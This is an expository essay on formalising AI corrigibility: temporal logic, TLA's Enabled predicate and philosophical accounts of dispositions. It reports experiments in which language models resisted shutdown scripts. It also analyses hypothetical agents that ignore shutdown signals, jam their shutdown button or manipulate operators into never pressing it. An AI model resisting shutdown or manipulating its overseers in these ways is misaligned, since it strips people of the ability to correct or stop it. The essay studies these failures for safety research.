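# Why "stays corrigible" cannot be written as a temporal invariant, and which formal languages come closer

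## Corrigibility, runs of a system and the always-operator

Corrigibility is a property that some AI safety researchers want advanced artificial agents to have. A corrigible agent is disposed to tolerate or assist correction and shutdown by its operators, and not to undermine their ability to correct it. An agent can be corrigible even if nobody ever tries to shut it down, much as a fuse can be sound even if there is never a short circuit.

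Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for stating what must hold while a system runs. Engineers use it to write requirements such as "the two traffic lights are never green together", which a program can check against a model of the system. Many of these requirements have the form "always φ", where φ is a condition. "The agent stays corrigible" sounds like a requirement of this form, but determining whether it is one requires precise definitions of both "corrigible" and "always".

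### The 2015 definition

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the notion in response to a worry about agents that maximise the expected value of a utility function, a numerical score over outcomes. Such an agent will usually score better by its present function if it keeps running and keeps that function. It therefore has a reason to resist shutdown and reprogramming, even if it understands that its programmers meant to give it a different goal.

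How far present systems bear this out is disputed. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would run a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When a prompt told the models to comply, GPT-5 resisted 0% of the time, o3 2% and Grok 4 72%. Thorstad thinks this is weak evidence for any broad conclusion, because the experiment used a single task with no serious harm at stake, and a team at DeepMind found that clearer instructions removed the behaviour in three leading models.

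The definition by Soares and colleagues has four clauses, which they present as a minimum. A corrigible agent must:

1. tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
2. not attempt to manipulate or deceive its programmers;
3. tend to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons if they break, or at least tell the programmers about the breakage;
4. preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new subsystems, so that any new agent it creates is corrigible too.

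### Obedience and non-influence

Soares and colleagues then narrowed the problem to a shutdown button. In their model, the agent acts once, observes whether the programmers press the button, and acts again. They looked for a utility function that would meet five desiderata. It should give the agent an incentive to shut down if the button is pressed, no incentive to prevent the press, and no incentive to cause it. It should favour building new agents only insofar as those agents also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise, the agent should pursue the ordinary goal its programmers specified. These desiderata concern shutdown, while the four clauses concern correction in general. The two lists are easy to confuse because later writers sometimes treat the shutdown problem as the whole of corrigibility. Nayebi (2026), for example, restates the five desiderata as the definition of corrigibility.

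Corrigibility in the shutdown case has two separate requirements. *Obedience* is shutting down when asked, and *non-influence* is not steering whether one is asked.

An agent can obey a shutdown button and still have reason to disable it, as a simple proposal that Soares and colleagues examine and reject shows. The proposal scores the agent by its ordinary goal if nobody presses the button. If someone does, the agent gets a fixed reward for shutting down and a smaller one for carrying on, so it always obeys a press. In an illustrative case, ordinary work scores 10, shutting down after a press scores 2, carrying on after a press scores 0, and the chance of a press is one half. Leaving the button alone then scores 6 on average. Jamming it takes 1 point off the score for ordinary work but rules out a press, so the agent scores 9. The agent therefore jams the button, although it would have shut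 down had a press come through.

Raising the reward for shutdown to 20 only reverses the problem. Leaving the button alone is now worth 15 and ensuring that it is pressed is worth 20, so the agent has a reason to get itself shut down, if necessary by doing enough harm that its programmers press the button. Soares and colleagues prove general versions of both results.

Researchers disagree about how much influence a corrigible agent may have over its own shutdown. Elliott Thornley's version of the shutdown problem, as Thorstad reports it, forbids an agent from either preventing or causing the press of its shutdown button. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) has the same two prohibitions. Thorstad keeps the ban on preventing shutdown requests but drops the ban on causing them, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe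 may do well to encourage its own shutdown. Thorstad also requires obedience only in specified circumstances. Dropping the ban has some merit, since an agent that honestly warns of its own faults poses little danger, but the ban was meant to rule out the harm-doing agent of the last paragraph. The disagreement does not affect the examples below, because every agent in them that influences its shutdown does so to avoid it.

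*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) illustrates both demands with a chatbot trained to keep people talking for as long as possible. The chatbot can shape the conversation so that the user never asks to stop, or it can wait until the user asks and then open a new chat window. Carey and Everitt measure obedience from the human's request until the system and any subagents have shut down, so an agent that had cut the wire from its shutdown button would count as disobedient on their definition. This report measures obedience only from when the shutdown signal reaches the agent, and places anything the agent does to keep the signal from arriving under non-influence. The choice is minor, but it determines how to classify an agent that jams its button.

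Carey and Everitt also point out that the clause on manipulation concerns what an agent *attempts*, and so depends on its intentions. Their own definition is based on behaviour, partly because one can test behaviour without access to an agent's internals. The examples below are also based on behaviour, including how an agent would behave in situations that may never arise.

### States, labels and runs

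*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) surveys ways to specify and check the behavior of agents built on language models, and reports that temporal logic has become the dominant specification language. Anyone who wants a checkable guarantee of corrigibility is therefore likely to try it early. The usual starting point is linear-time temporal logic (LTL), whose formulas are true or false of single runs. The definitions here are essentially those in Finkbeiner's *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2023).

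A *state* is a complete configuration of the system at one moment. Its *label* is the set of basic facts true in it, such as "the valve is open". A *transition system* (Finkbeiner's term is "Kripke structure") has a set of labelled states, one initial state, and arrows from each state to the states that may come next. Every state has at least one outgoing arrow, so the system can always continue. When a machine has stopped for good, the only arrow from its state leads back to the same state.

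A *run* begins in the initial state and follows the arrows forever. Finkbeiner reserves the word "trace" for the sequence of labels along a run, but the truth of an LTL formula depends only on those labels, so "run" and "trace" can be synonyms here. If a state has several arrows, the system has several possible runs, only one of which actually happens. Something outside the machine, such as the weather or a person who can press a button, may determine which one.

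### The always-operator and an invariant that works

LTL combines basic facts with the ordinary connectives (¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", → for "if … then") and adds operators for time. At a given step of a run:

- X φ, "next φ", is true if φ is true at the following step;
- F φ, "eventually φ", is true if φ is true at this step or at some later one;
- G φ, "always φ", is true if φ is true at this step and at every later one.

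Finkbeiner derives F and G from a more basic operator, "until". The formula φ U ψ is true if ψ is true now or later and φ is true at every step before that. F φ ("eventually φ") is then defined as true U φ, and G φ ("always φ") as ¬F¬φ, which means that φ never fails from now on.

A run satisfies a formula if the formula is true at its first step, step 0. A system satisfies a formula if every run from its initial state does. "The formula holds" can therefore be a claim about one run or about all of them.

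Take a water tank with an inlet valve, and the requirement that the valve is never open while the tank is full:

G ¬(open ∧ full)

Suppose the valve is open at steps 0 and 1, the tank is full at step 2 with the valve shut, and the valve opens again at step 4, after some water has drained. If this cycle repeats, the run satisfies the formula. If the controller reacts one step late, the valve is still open at step 2, so that step's label contains both "open" and "full". The run then violates the formula, whatever happens afterwards.

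The requirement suits LTL well because its condition concerns one moment at a time, and a state's label is enough to determine whether the condition holds there. Katoen (2019), in *Model Checking*, defines an invariant in this strict sense, as a condition without temporal operators that must hold at every position of the run. A system satisfies such an invariant if and only if every reachable state meets the condition, so a program can check it by reading the label of each reachable state, even though the runs are endless.

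The valve requirement is also a safety formula, as *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the term, because every run that violates it has a finite prefix that already proves the violation. A monitor on the real tank could sound an alarm at step 2. *How undecidable are HyperLTL and HyperCTL∗?* (Fortin, Kuijer and colleagues, 2022) gives the general pattern as G ¬bad, meaning that the named bad condition never holds.

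### Four machines

Four small machines will serve as test cases from here on. Each consists of an agent at work, an operator, a shutdown button and a wire from the button to the agent. There are three basic facts:

- r: the operator reaches for the button;
- p: the shutdown signal arrives at the agent;
- off: the agent is shut down.

At step 0 the agent makes an opening move, before the operator can act. From step 1 on, the operator may reach for the button at any step while the agent is running. If the wire and button are intact, the signal arrives at the same step, so r implies p at that step. No signal arrives unless the operator reaches for the button, and shutdown is permanent.

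The *complier* simply gets on with its work. If a signal arrives, the complier is off from the next step onwards.

The *defier* also gets on with its work, and goes on doing so after the signal arrives, however many times the operator tries.

The *blocker* jams the button on its first move. The operator can still reach for the button, but no signal arrives. The blocker has the same shutdown routine as the complier, so a signal that did arrive would switch it off at the next step.

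The *persuader* uses its first move to talk the operator out of ever pressing the button. The button, the wire and the shutdown routine all work, so the persuader too would obey a signal.

These machines simplify three options that Soares and colleagues list for a capable agent that wants to keep running: disabling its shutdown code, physically preventing the programmers from pressing the shutdown button, and manipulating them into not pressing it. They also list building new agents that have no shutdown button, but that option needs machines that change or multiply over time, so we can leave it for later.

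Here is one run of each machine. The operator will reach for the button at step 2 if nothing interferes. A dash marks a step where none of the three facts is true.

| Machine | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complier | – | – | r, p | off | off |
| Defier | – | – | r, p | – | – |
| Blocker | – | – | r | – | – |
| Persuader | – | – | – | – | – |

Of the four, only the complier is corrigible, with both obedience and non-influence. The defier leaves the operator free to send a signal but then ignores it, so it lacks obedience. The blocker and the persuader are obedient but lack non-influence.

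Plenty of innocent conduct makes a shutdown less likely, so the persuader can't be faulted for that alone. Soares and colleagues mention an agent that takes extra trouble to make a new subagent corrigible, which reassures its programmers. The persuader is different because, by stipulation, it manipulates the operator in order to keep the button unpressed.

### The candidate formula

The obvious first attempt at a formula for the shutdown case is

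G(p → X off)

The formula requires that, at every step, if the signal arrives (p), the agent is off at the next step. On the complier's run in the table, p is true at step 2 and off is true at step 3. At the other steps p is false, and a conditional with a false first half counts as true ("vacuous truth"), so the formula is true of the run. On the defier's run, p is true at step 2 but off is false at step 3, so the formula is false, and the first four steps are enough to prove it.

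This is not yet an invariant by Katoen's strict standard, since X looks one step ahead and an invariant condition may contain no temporal operator. Adding a basic fact q, "a signal arrived one step ago", makes it possible to require G(q → off) instead, which is true of exactly the same runs. So nothing is lost by using *temporal invariant* for any requirement of the form "always φ", whether or not φ contains temporal operators.

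Chance is a more serious complication for real agents. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* criticizes standard temporal logics because they treat a property as either satisfied or not, while the safety of an agent built on a language model is probabilistic. One remedy, which *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* adopts, is to pair an LTL formula with a threshold and require the formula to hold with at least that probability. The four machines respond to signals without any randomness, so they don't need a threshold. Anyone who adds one still has to choose the formula it applies to.

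In the sentence *the agent stays corrigible*, "stays" corresponds naturally to G. "Corrigible", in the shutdown case, means that the agent would shut down if the signal arrived, and that it leaves the operator free to send it. Is there any condition φ, whether p → X off or another, such that "always φ" is true of a run exactly when the agent is corrigible throughout that run?

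## Why no formula about the actual run can say that an agent is corrigible

No such condition exists if φ may use only the facts r, p and off, because a corrigible agent and an incorrigible one can have identical runs.

### The same-run argument

Suppose the operator never reaches for the button. The complier gets on with its work, the defier gets on with its work, and none of the three facts is ever true. Call this the *quiet run*. In the table of runs it would be a row of dashes that never ends. The argument has three premises:

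1. If the operator never reaches for the button, the complier and the defier produce the same run, label for label.
2. Whether an LTL formula is true of a run depends only on the labels along that run.
3. The complier is corrigible and the defier is not.

Any LTL formula offered as a statement of corrigibility is either true or false of the quiet run. If it is true, the defier wrongly counts as corrigible, and if it is false, the complier wrongly counts as not corrigible. So no LTL formula is true of a run exactly when the agent is corrigible.

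The candidate G(p → X off) wrongly passes the defier because p is never true on the quiet run, which makes the formula vacuously true. Even G(p → X ¬off), which requires the agent to *ignore* every signal, is true of that run. Engineers know this problem well. In *A Science of Concurrent Programs*, Lamport (2025) notes that a program that does nothing satisfies most safety properties. He therefore advises anyone who has shown that two processes never use a shared resource at once to check also that a process can use it.

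Requiring a button press, as in F p ∧ G(p → X off), avoids vacuous truth but makes the formula false of the quiet run. The complier then fails it only because nobody pressed the button.

A run that includes a press doesn't show that the agent is corrigible either. Imagine a machine that ignores the signal but has a timer that switches it off at step 3. If the operator presses at step 2, the machine's run is identical to the complier's run in the table, with r and p at step 2 and off from step 3 onwards. If the operator had pressed at step 1, the machine would still have worked through step 2. As a commenter on *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, a 2021 post by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, points out, people want the press to *cause* the shutdown, but a fact about one sequence of events captures only a coincidence between the two.

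A richer logic of the same kind would not help. Lamport (1990), in *A Temporal Logic of Actions*, gives premise 2 in its general form: in a linear-time logic, the meaning of a formula is a function that assigns "true" or "false" to each infinite sequence of states. A function can't give two answers for one input. Operators for the past, for counting or for anything else along the run would make more functions available, but every one of them would still treat the complier and the defier alike on the quiet run. (Requiring the formula to hold on all the runs a machine could have is a different proposal, and it does tell these two machines apart.)

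The argument covers only what a formula about one run can express. People may still learn whether an agent is corrigible from evidence outside the run. An engineer who reads the defier's program, or presses the button on an identical copy, can learn that the defier is not corrigible even though the original never receives a signal. Someone who has only a complete record of r, p and off for all time could not tell which machine produced it.

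### An instance from 2015

Soares and colleagues in effect proved an instance of this argument, though for a different purpose. One design they study in their two-action model, *utility indifference*, scores the agent by its ordinary goal if nobody presses the button, and by a shutdown goal plus a balancing term if somebody does.

Their Theorem 3 shows that after a press, the indifference agent chooses its final action just as an agent with only the shutdown goal would, so it shuts down. Theorem 5 compares the indifference agent with an agent that has only the ordinary goal and believes that nobody will press the button. The two agents choose the same first action, and if nobody presses the button, they also choose the same final action.

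In a history without a press, the two agents do the same things from beginning to end. The chance of a press is also the same for both, since in this model it depends only on the first action. But after a press, one would have shut down, while the other would have carried on whenever that scored better by its ordinary goal.

The indifference agent is designed to match the ordinary agent before the press, because the fifth desideratum requires the agent to pursue its ordinary goal "otherwise". As a result, it will accept any action that is slightly better for the ordinary goal, even one that destroys its own ability to shut down. Soares and colleagues therefore don't regard it as a solution to the shutdown problem. The two agents differ in obedience, which is enough for the argument, but neither is fully corrigible.

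### "It did nothing wrong"

One might reject premise 3. The defier did its work and resisted nobody on the quiet run, so it seems unfair to call it incorrigible.

"Incorrigible" describes how an agent is disposed to respond, so this reply is wrong to treat it as an accusation. The description can be true or false before anything has tested it. Similarly, a piece of thick copper wire in a fuse box carries ordinary current as well as a fuse does, but we can say that it isn't a fuse without waiting for a short circuit.

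One could instead define "corrigible" by conduct alone, so that an agent is corrigible on a run if it never ignores a signal. G(p → X off) expresses that notion exactly, and the same-run argument doesn't apply to it. But the notion is of little use to an operator, who wants to know whether the button will work *before* pressing it. It also makes the agent's corrigibility depend on the operator's choices. The defier would be corrigible on Monday, when the operator left the button alone, and incorrigible on Tuesday, when the operator pressed it, with no change in the machine.

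A second commenter on Byrnes's post answers a closely related objection. Any policy (a rule that fixes what an agent does in each situation) would produce certain actions in the real world, so why shouldn't we be content with an agent that simply takes those actions? The commenter replies that some of what people want from a corrigible AI concerns the policy itself, including what it would do in cases that don't come up. The complier and the defier take the same actions on the quiet run, but they follow different policies.

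### Putting the agent's inner workings into the run

Premise 1 is easier to dispute. The two machines produce the same run only because the labels leave so much out. The complier has a working shutdown routine and the defier doesn't, and a fuller record would show this difference.

Byrnes arrived at a version of this reply in the discussion of his post. He had proposed an AI that scores each of its plans on two concepts, "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips in the universe" and "the humans will remain in control", and picks a plan that does well on both. A commenter objected that being able to turn an AI off is counterfactual, because it depends on what would happen if people wanted to turn it off. Byrnes first answered by ranking histories. The best is one where he doesn't press the switch, the next best is one where he presses it and the AI turns off, and the worst is one where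 he presses it and the AI stays on. The commenter replied that this ranking would give an AI a reason to manipulate people over whether they press. The four machines illustrate this, since an agent that pursued the ranking would do best on the quiet run, and the persuader's method is a reliable way to produce that run.

Byrnes then suggested viewing every possible history of the universe from the outside and scoring it by how corrigible the AI is in it. Histories in which the AI disables its shutoff switch or manipulates people in ways they don't endorse would score badly. The score could even depend on what happens inside the AI's algorithm.

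The commenter worried that this proposal is self-referential. Suppose the best history is one in which the AI plays tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. Now suppose an AI searches through many strategies, finds that tit-for-tat ranks highest and adopts it. This AI is running a different and larger program than tit-for-tat, so its history isn't the one that ranked highest. That is a problem for an agent that takes the ranking as its goal, but not for an outside observer who only wants to classify histories, which is all we need here.

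The reply does defeat premise 1 for histories that include enough of the machinery. Let k be the fact "the shutdown routine is in memory and intact". Then G k is true of the complier's quiet run and false of the defier's. But k is a poor substitute for obedience. One machine could hold an intact shutdown routine that no signal can trigger, and another could lack the routine but obey through a relay that cuts its power. We could replace k with a longer description or a list of approved designs, but to decide which designs qualify, we would still have to ask what each would do if a signal arrived. Whoever scores the quiet history therefore has to look at the program in it and work out how it would respond to an input that never came. Judging whether "the humans will remain in control" takes the same work, because people can be in control of a machine without ever using that control.

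In a later comment on *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, a reader notes that the utility functions in the 2015 paper already apply to complete histories, consisting of the first action, the observation and the second action. The attempts that failed in 2015 therefore already scored histories instead of final states. Byrnes thanked the reader for the correction, and in a later exchange he described himself as somewhat more sceptical of his research direction than he had been two years earlier.

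In a sense, a score over histories can capture obedience, as Theorem 3 suggests. A utility function assigns a value to every history, with or without a press, and we can compare those values to work out what the agent does after a press. We can't work this out from the value of the one history that actually happens.

### Adding a fact called "corrigible"

There is a shorter way to change the labels. Add a basic fact c, "the agent is corrigible", to the label of each state in which the agent is corrigible, and require

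G c

The formula is true of the complier's quiet run and false of the defier's. It even meets Katoen's strict definition of an invariant, because c contains no temporal operator.

As it stands, this is cheating, because nothing in G c connects c with signals or shutdown. If someone mistakenly labelled the defier's states with c, G c would be true of the defier too. Every basic fact depends on correct labelling, but a sensor can determine whether a tank is full from the state of the tank, while c depends on what would follow if a signal arrived. The reply therefore needs a definition of c that settles which states should have it.

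Lamport's temporal logic of actions (TLA) provides the means. Besides conditions on single states, TLA has *actions*, which are true or false of a step from one state to another. An ordinary variable stands for its value before the step, and a primed variable for its value after it, so the action x′ = x + 1 is true of every step that raises x by one. For any action A, Lamport defines a condition called Enabled:

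Enabled A is true in state s if and only if there is some state t such that the step from s to t is an A step.

In one of his examples, two processes share a semaphore, a counter that serves as a lock. The action by which a process takes the lock is enabled exactly when that process has reached the relevant line of its program and the counter is above zero. A claim about what could happen next becomes a condition on the current values of the variables, so Enabled A is a *state predicate*, a condition that is true or false of a single state, like "the tank is full".

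### A predicate for readiness to shut down

Since TLA describes steps as well as states, we can attach the signal to a step. A *press-step* is a step during which the signal arrives. On the complier's run in the table it is the step from 2 to 3, and it ends in a state where off is true. The fact q from the last section, "a signal arrived one step ago", is true in whatever state a press-step ends in. Finally, let N be the system's *next-state action*, which is true of exactly those steps that the whole system of agent, operator, button and wire can take. Then define

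ready = Enabled(N ∧ q′) ∧ ¬Enabled(N ∧ q′ ∧ ¬off′)

The first half requires that a press-step is possible. The second half requires that no possible press-step ends with the agent still running. The invariant is

G(off ∨ ready)

evaluated from step 1, when the operator can first act. The "off ∨" is there to exempt an agent that has already shut down. Here is how the machines fare on the quiet run, which all four of them can produce:

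| Machine | Is a press-step possible? | Does every possible press-step end in off? | ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complier | Yes | Yes | True |
| Defier | Yes | No | False |
| Blocker | No | Yes, vacuously | False |
| Persuader | Depends on N | Yes | Depends on N |

The blocker's row shows why the definition needs its first half. Without that half, a machine could pass by making press-steps impossible, because the second half would then be vacuously true.

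The persuader's row depends on how we describe its operator. The persuader passes if N includes a step in which the operator presses the button after being talked out of it, on the grounds that the button still works, and fails if N has no such step. Enabled is all-or-nothing, so an agent that cut the chance of a press from one half to one in a million would leave the press-step enabled. The predicate therefore captures obedience much better than non-influence.

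An example from the TLA documentation, which Barnett (2022) raises with a TLA discussion group in *Simple Question*, shows why the definition of "ready" needs N. A system starts with x = 0 and adds 1 at each step. The action x′ = x + 2 is enabled in every state the system reaches, because there is always a number two greater than x, yet the system never takes such a step. "Enabled" means only that some suitable next state exists, whether or not the system can move to it. Without N, "ready" would be false of every machine, including the complier, because there is always some imaginable state in which a signal has just arrived and the agent is still running. Lamport (1998), in *Proving Possibility Properties*, avoids the problem in the same way, by combining the action with the system's next-state action before applying Enabled.

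### Where the possibility went

If G(off ∨ ready) distinguishes the complier from the defier on the quiet run, then either one of the premises does not hold or we are no longer using a single formula. Which of these is the case depends on how we write N.

The complier and the defier can take different steps, so each has its own next-state action, N. Writing each machine's N into the definition gives two different formulas. The complier's formula is true of the quiet run, and the defier's is false of it. All three premises still hold, because each formula's truth value still depends only on the run. But we have no single formula that we could apply to any run, without knowing which machine produced it, to find out whether the agent was corrigible.

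Lamport makes the same distinction about a related claim, "it is always possible for P to become true eventually". No linear-time formula has that meaning for every system, but for any particular system one can write a formula that expresses it by mentioning the system's own specification. His 2025 book uses "property" to mean a condition that is true or false of a single run. That a program *might* set x to 0 is not a property in this sense, but a property that explicitly mentions the program's actions can express it.

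Alternatively, we can keep to one formula by adding a variable m that records which machine is running and writing a single N that allows one set of steps if m is "complier" and another if m is "defier". The two quiet runs then differ in the value of m at every step, so premise 1 is false. Making "ready" a basic fact and adding it to the labels has the same effect. Either way, the information that distinguishes the machines comes from a description of steps that neither takes.

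The result is still an invariant. Lamport classifies the claim that an action is always enabled as a safety property, and distinguishes it from claims about what is possible eventually. A program can check G(off ∨ ready) by visiting each reachable state and examining the transitions out of it.

The usefulness of the check depends on N. Lamport sees little point in proving that a user can press q on a keyboard, since we already know that, except as a test of the model. A model that rules out an event the system cannot prevent is wrong. A shutdown button is different because a capable agent may be able to prevent the press. If an engineer treated the button like the keyboard and wrote N so that a press was always possible, the model would leave out the jammed button, and the blocker would pass the check.

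In G(off ∨ ready), the operator G ("always") does exactly what it did for the water tank, so the difficulty comes from the condition it applies to. The predicate "ready" now contains the modal content of "corrigible", meaning what could happen and what would follow if it did. Whether "ready" is true therefore depends on steps that the run may never include.

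## What a disposition is, and where it parts from a conditional

The predicate "ready" describes a machine by what would happen if a signal arrived. Philosophers call such a property a *disposition*, and their usual example is fragility. A fragile glass breaks when something strikes it, but a glass can be fragile without ever breaking. The blow is the *trigger* and the breaking is the *manifestation*.

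A disposition usually also has a *causal basis*, a property of the object that helps to bring about the manifestation. *The Metaphysics of Dispositions* (McKitrick, 1999) explains that the basis of a glass's fragility is the way its silicon is bonded. A strain breaks some of the bonds and starts a chain reaction. An eggshell is also fragile but has a different structure, so one disposition can have many bases.

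For obedience, the trigger is the arrival of the signal and the manifestation is shutdown at the next step. The complier's basis is its shutdown routine. Another obedient machine might have a different basis, so the fact k ("the shutdown routine is in memory and intact") was a poor substitute for obedience.

### The simple conditional analysis

Philosophers encountered the problem of vacuous truth long before research on shutdown buttons began. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes a rule that Rudolf Carnap proposed for the word "soluble": if something is put into water, it is soluble if and only if it dissolves. Carnap's first "if" was the "if" of ordinary logic, so the rule is trivially true of a sugar cube that never touches water and doesn't determine whether the cube is soluble. A rule of the same form for "obedient" would not determine whether any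 machine on the quiet run is obedient.

Later philosophers therefore turned to conditionals with "would". The *simple conditional analysis*, which Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine all endorsed, is this:

x is disposed to M when C if and only if x would M if C.

Here C is the trigger and M the manifestation. To evaluate "would", we consider a situation in which C holds and which otherwise resembles the actual one (a later section makes this precise). On this analysis, an agent is obedient at a given step if and only if a signal arriving at that step would result in the agent being off at the next. This correctly classifies the complier as obedient and the defier as not obedient on the quiet run.

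Most philosophers now think the simple analysis is false. Their counterexamples are about wires, glasses and sorcerers, but each has a counterpart involving a machine with a shutdown button.

### Finks

Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, credits the refutation to C. B. Martin, whose main example is a device called an electro-fink. A wire is live if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. The electro-fink is attached to a dead wire, senses when a conductor is about to touch the wire, and makes the wire live just in time. The wire would conduct if touched, even though it is dead while nothing touches it. The device can also run in reverse and make a live wire go dead when a conductor approaches, so that the wire is live but would not conduct if touched. A disposition that would vanish as soon as its trigger occurred is *finkish*.

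A wire with a fast circuit-breaker can be disposed to electrocute people even though nobody who touched it would be electrocuted, because the breaker lets some current through but not enough to electrocute anyone. Lewis uses this case to answer a possible objection about timing. If the device needs a moment to act, some current flows first and the conditional is true after all, while if it acts instantly, the example is a fantasy that proves little. Lewis replies that many manifestations take time, so a device can prevent them without acting instantly.

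A *finkish complier* has the same shutdown routine as the complier. The routine needs the whole step between the signal and the shutdown, but the signal also sets off a rewrite that deletes the routine before it finishes. If a signal arrived, the agent would carry on working. Until a signal arrives, is this agent disposed to obey?

The answer depends on where the rewrite comes from. Suppose that a saboteur on another computer watches the wire, ready to delete the routine. Lewis has a similar example, in which a sorcerer watches over a glass and will cast a spell to protect it the moment anything strikes it. The sorcerer has not yet done anything to the glass, which is an exact duplicate of fragile glasses from the same production line, so Lewis concludes that it is fragile too. By the same reasoning, the agent is still disposed to obey, although pressing its button would be useless.

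Now suppose the rewrite is part of the agent's own program. Handfield, in *Unfinkable dispositions*, develops Sungho Choi's suggestion that an object with a built-in fink lacks the disposition the fink would remove. If the sorcerer enchants the glass in advance so that it will turn itself rubbery when struck, the glass seems to be non-fragile in an odd way. Lewis thinks such a glass has both a finkish disposition to break and an ordinary disposition not to break.

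The disagreement matters little here, because an agent that deletes its own shutdown routine when the signal arrives is a defier on either view, though its mechanism is unusual. On Handfield's view, it was never obedient. On Lewis's view, it has a disposition to obey that it could never manifest, and also a disposition to carry on that it would manifest every time. From here on, "finkish complier" means the saboteur's target.

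### Masks and mimics

In a second group of counterexamples, due to Mark Johnston and Alexander Bird, the causal basis stays the same. A carefully packed fragile glass would not break if struck, because the packing interrupts the process that leads from the blow to the breaking without changing the glass. Johnston calls this a *mask*, and Bird calls it an *antidote*, since an antidote stops a poison from killing without changing the poison. Turyn notes in *On dispositional masks* that a mask can be present even if the trigger never occurs, so the actual course of events can't settle whether a disposition is masked. A record of the quiet run can't settle this either.

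The *masked complier* is an ordinary complier whose button works over a network that is down. The operator reaches for the button, no signal arrives, and the agent carries on. Whether this is a mask depends on what counts as the trigger. If the trigger is the operator's reaching for the button (r), the outage masks a disposition to shut down. If the trigger is the arrival of the signal (p), the outage masks nothing, because the trigger hasn't occurred. The agent would still shut down if a signal arrived.

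In terms of r, p and off, the masked complier can produce the same run as the blocker, with a reach at step 2 and nothing else. But the blocker jammed its button, whereas the masked complier had no part in the outage. The masked complier may still have a duty to act, since Soares and colleagues want a corrigible agent to tend to repair broken safety measures or report them. If it noticed the outage and kept quiet, it would still be obedient but would not meet their definition.

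A *mimic* produces the manifestation without the disposition. Lewis, crediting Daniel Nolan, describes a man who hates styrofoam. A styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and when the man hears it, he comes and tears the dish apart. If he is within earshot, the dish would end up broken if struck, but it doesn't seem to be fragile. Schlosser, in *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, discusses a sturdy iron pot attached to a grenade that a knock would set off.

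The corresponding machine is a *defier on a breaker*. Its program ignores the shutdown signal, as the ordinary defier's does, but an external breaker cuts its power whenever a signal passes along the wire. If a signal arrived, the machine would therefore be off at the next step.

Here is how the machines compare:

| Machine | Off if the operator reached for the button? | Off if the signal arrived? | Basis for obedience in the machine? |
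|---|---|---|---|
| Complier | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Defier | No | No | No |
| Finkish complier | No | No | Yes |
| Masked complier | No | Yes | Yes |
| Defier on a breaker | Yes | Yes | No |

The predicate "ready" has the same weakness as the simple analysis. If the next-state action N includes the breaker, every possible press-step ends with the defier off, so "ready" is true of the defier.

The breaker stops the machine, which is useful in an emergency. But Soares and colleagues call a system corrigible if it *cooperates* with a corrective intervention, and their desiderata concern the agent's incentives. If the defier ignores signals because it scores better by running, the breaker can stop it without changing that incentive, which also gives it a reason to remove the breaker. A copy of it in another building may have no breaker. A defier that would never interfere with the breaker is a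 milder case, since it at least tolerates being cut off.

Carey and Everitt deliberately allow for such cases. Their model separates the agent's decision to obey from the shutdown itself, so it can represent a person who shuts the agent down whatever it decides. Their condition for obedience depends only on the request and the shutdown, so an agent that defies the request but is shut off by a breaker still meets it.

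### Lewis's repaired analysis

Lewis gives up the simple analysis but keeps the idea of analysing dispositions with a conditional. In the notation used above, his proposal is that x is disposed at time t to M when C if and only if:

1. x has some intrinsic property B at t, such that
2. for some later time t′, if C happened at t and x kept B until t′,
3. C and x's having B would together cause x to M, and
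4. B would be everything that x's own properties contribute to that cause.

Clause 1 requires an *intrinsic* property, one that a thing has regardless of its surroundings, so exact duplicates always share it. Lewis gives the example of Willie, a weakling and a pacifist who has a very big brother. Anyone who picks a fight with Willie will get hurt, but the disposition responsible is the brother's.

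Clause 2 deals with finks. The sorcerer's glass would lose B if struck, but if it were struck and kept B, it would break. The second supposition is more far-fetched, but we can still ask what would follow from it. In the same way, the finkish complier would shut down if the signal arrived and the routine survived long enough to finish. Lewis holds only B fixed, because a glass whose whole intrinsic state stayed the same could not vibrate or bend, and so could not break. Likewise, an agent with a frozen memory could not run its shutdown routine.

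Clause 3 rules out irrelevant properties. Without it, the dead wire on the electro-fink would count as live because of any property it kept, such as its colour.

Under clause 4, half a basis does not count as a whole one. A defier might hold half of a shutdown routine, while an outside program would supply the other half if a signal arrived. The defier's half would help cause the shutdown, but the missing half would also have to be in the machine, so the defier does not yet have the disposition.

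The analysis therefore handles finks that remove a disposition and finks that supply one, but not masks. If something struck the packed glass, the glass would keep its molecular structure and still not break, so the analysis wrongly implies that it isn't disposed to break. With r as the trigger, the analysis implies for the same reason that the masked complier isn't disposed to comply.

Lewis answers by specifying the trigger more carefully. He suggests that a poison is a substance disposed to kill if someone takes it *without its antidote*. The packed glass would then be disposed to break when struck without packing, and we could drop the claim that it is disposed to break when struck. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this conflicts with his own argument about the sorcerer, which relied on the principle that exact duplicates have the same dispositions. An unpacked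 duplicate of the glass is surely disposed to break when struck, so by that principle the packed glass is too.

Turyn also objects to this strategy because there are infinitely many possible masks, so the list of exclusions would never end. And if the laws of nature involve chance, even a perfectly specific trigger could sometimes fail to produce its manifestation. Schlosser tries a different repair, replacing the supposition that x keeps B with the supposition that C and B affect each other only by jointly producing the manifestation. For the finkish complier, we would suppose that the signal does nothing to the routine except start it. Schlosser extends the idea to masks by applying a similar condition to the trigger and the manifestation.

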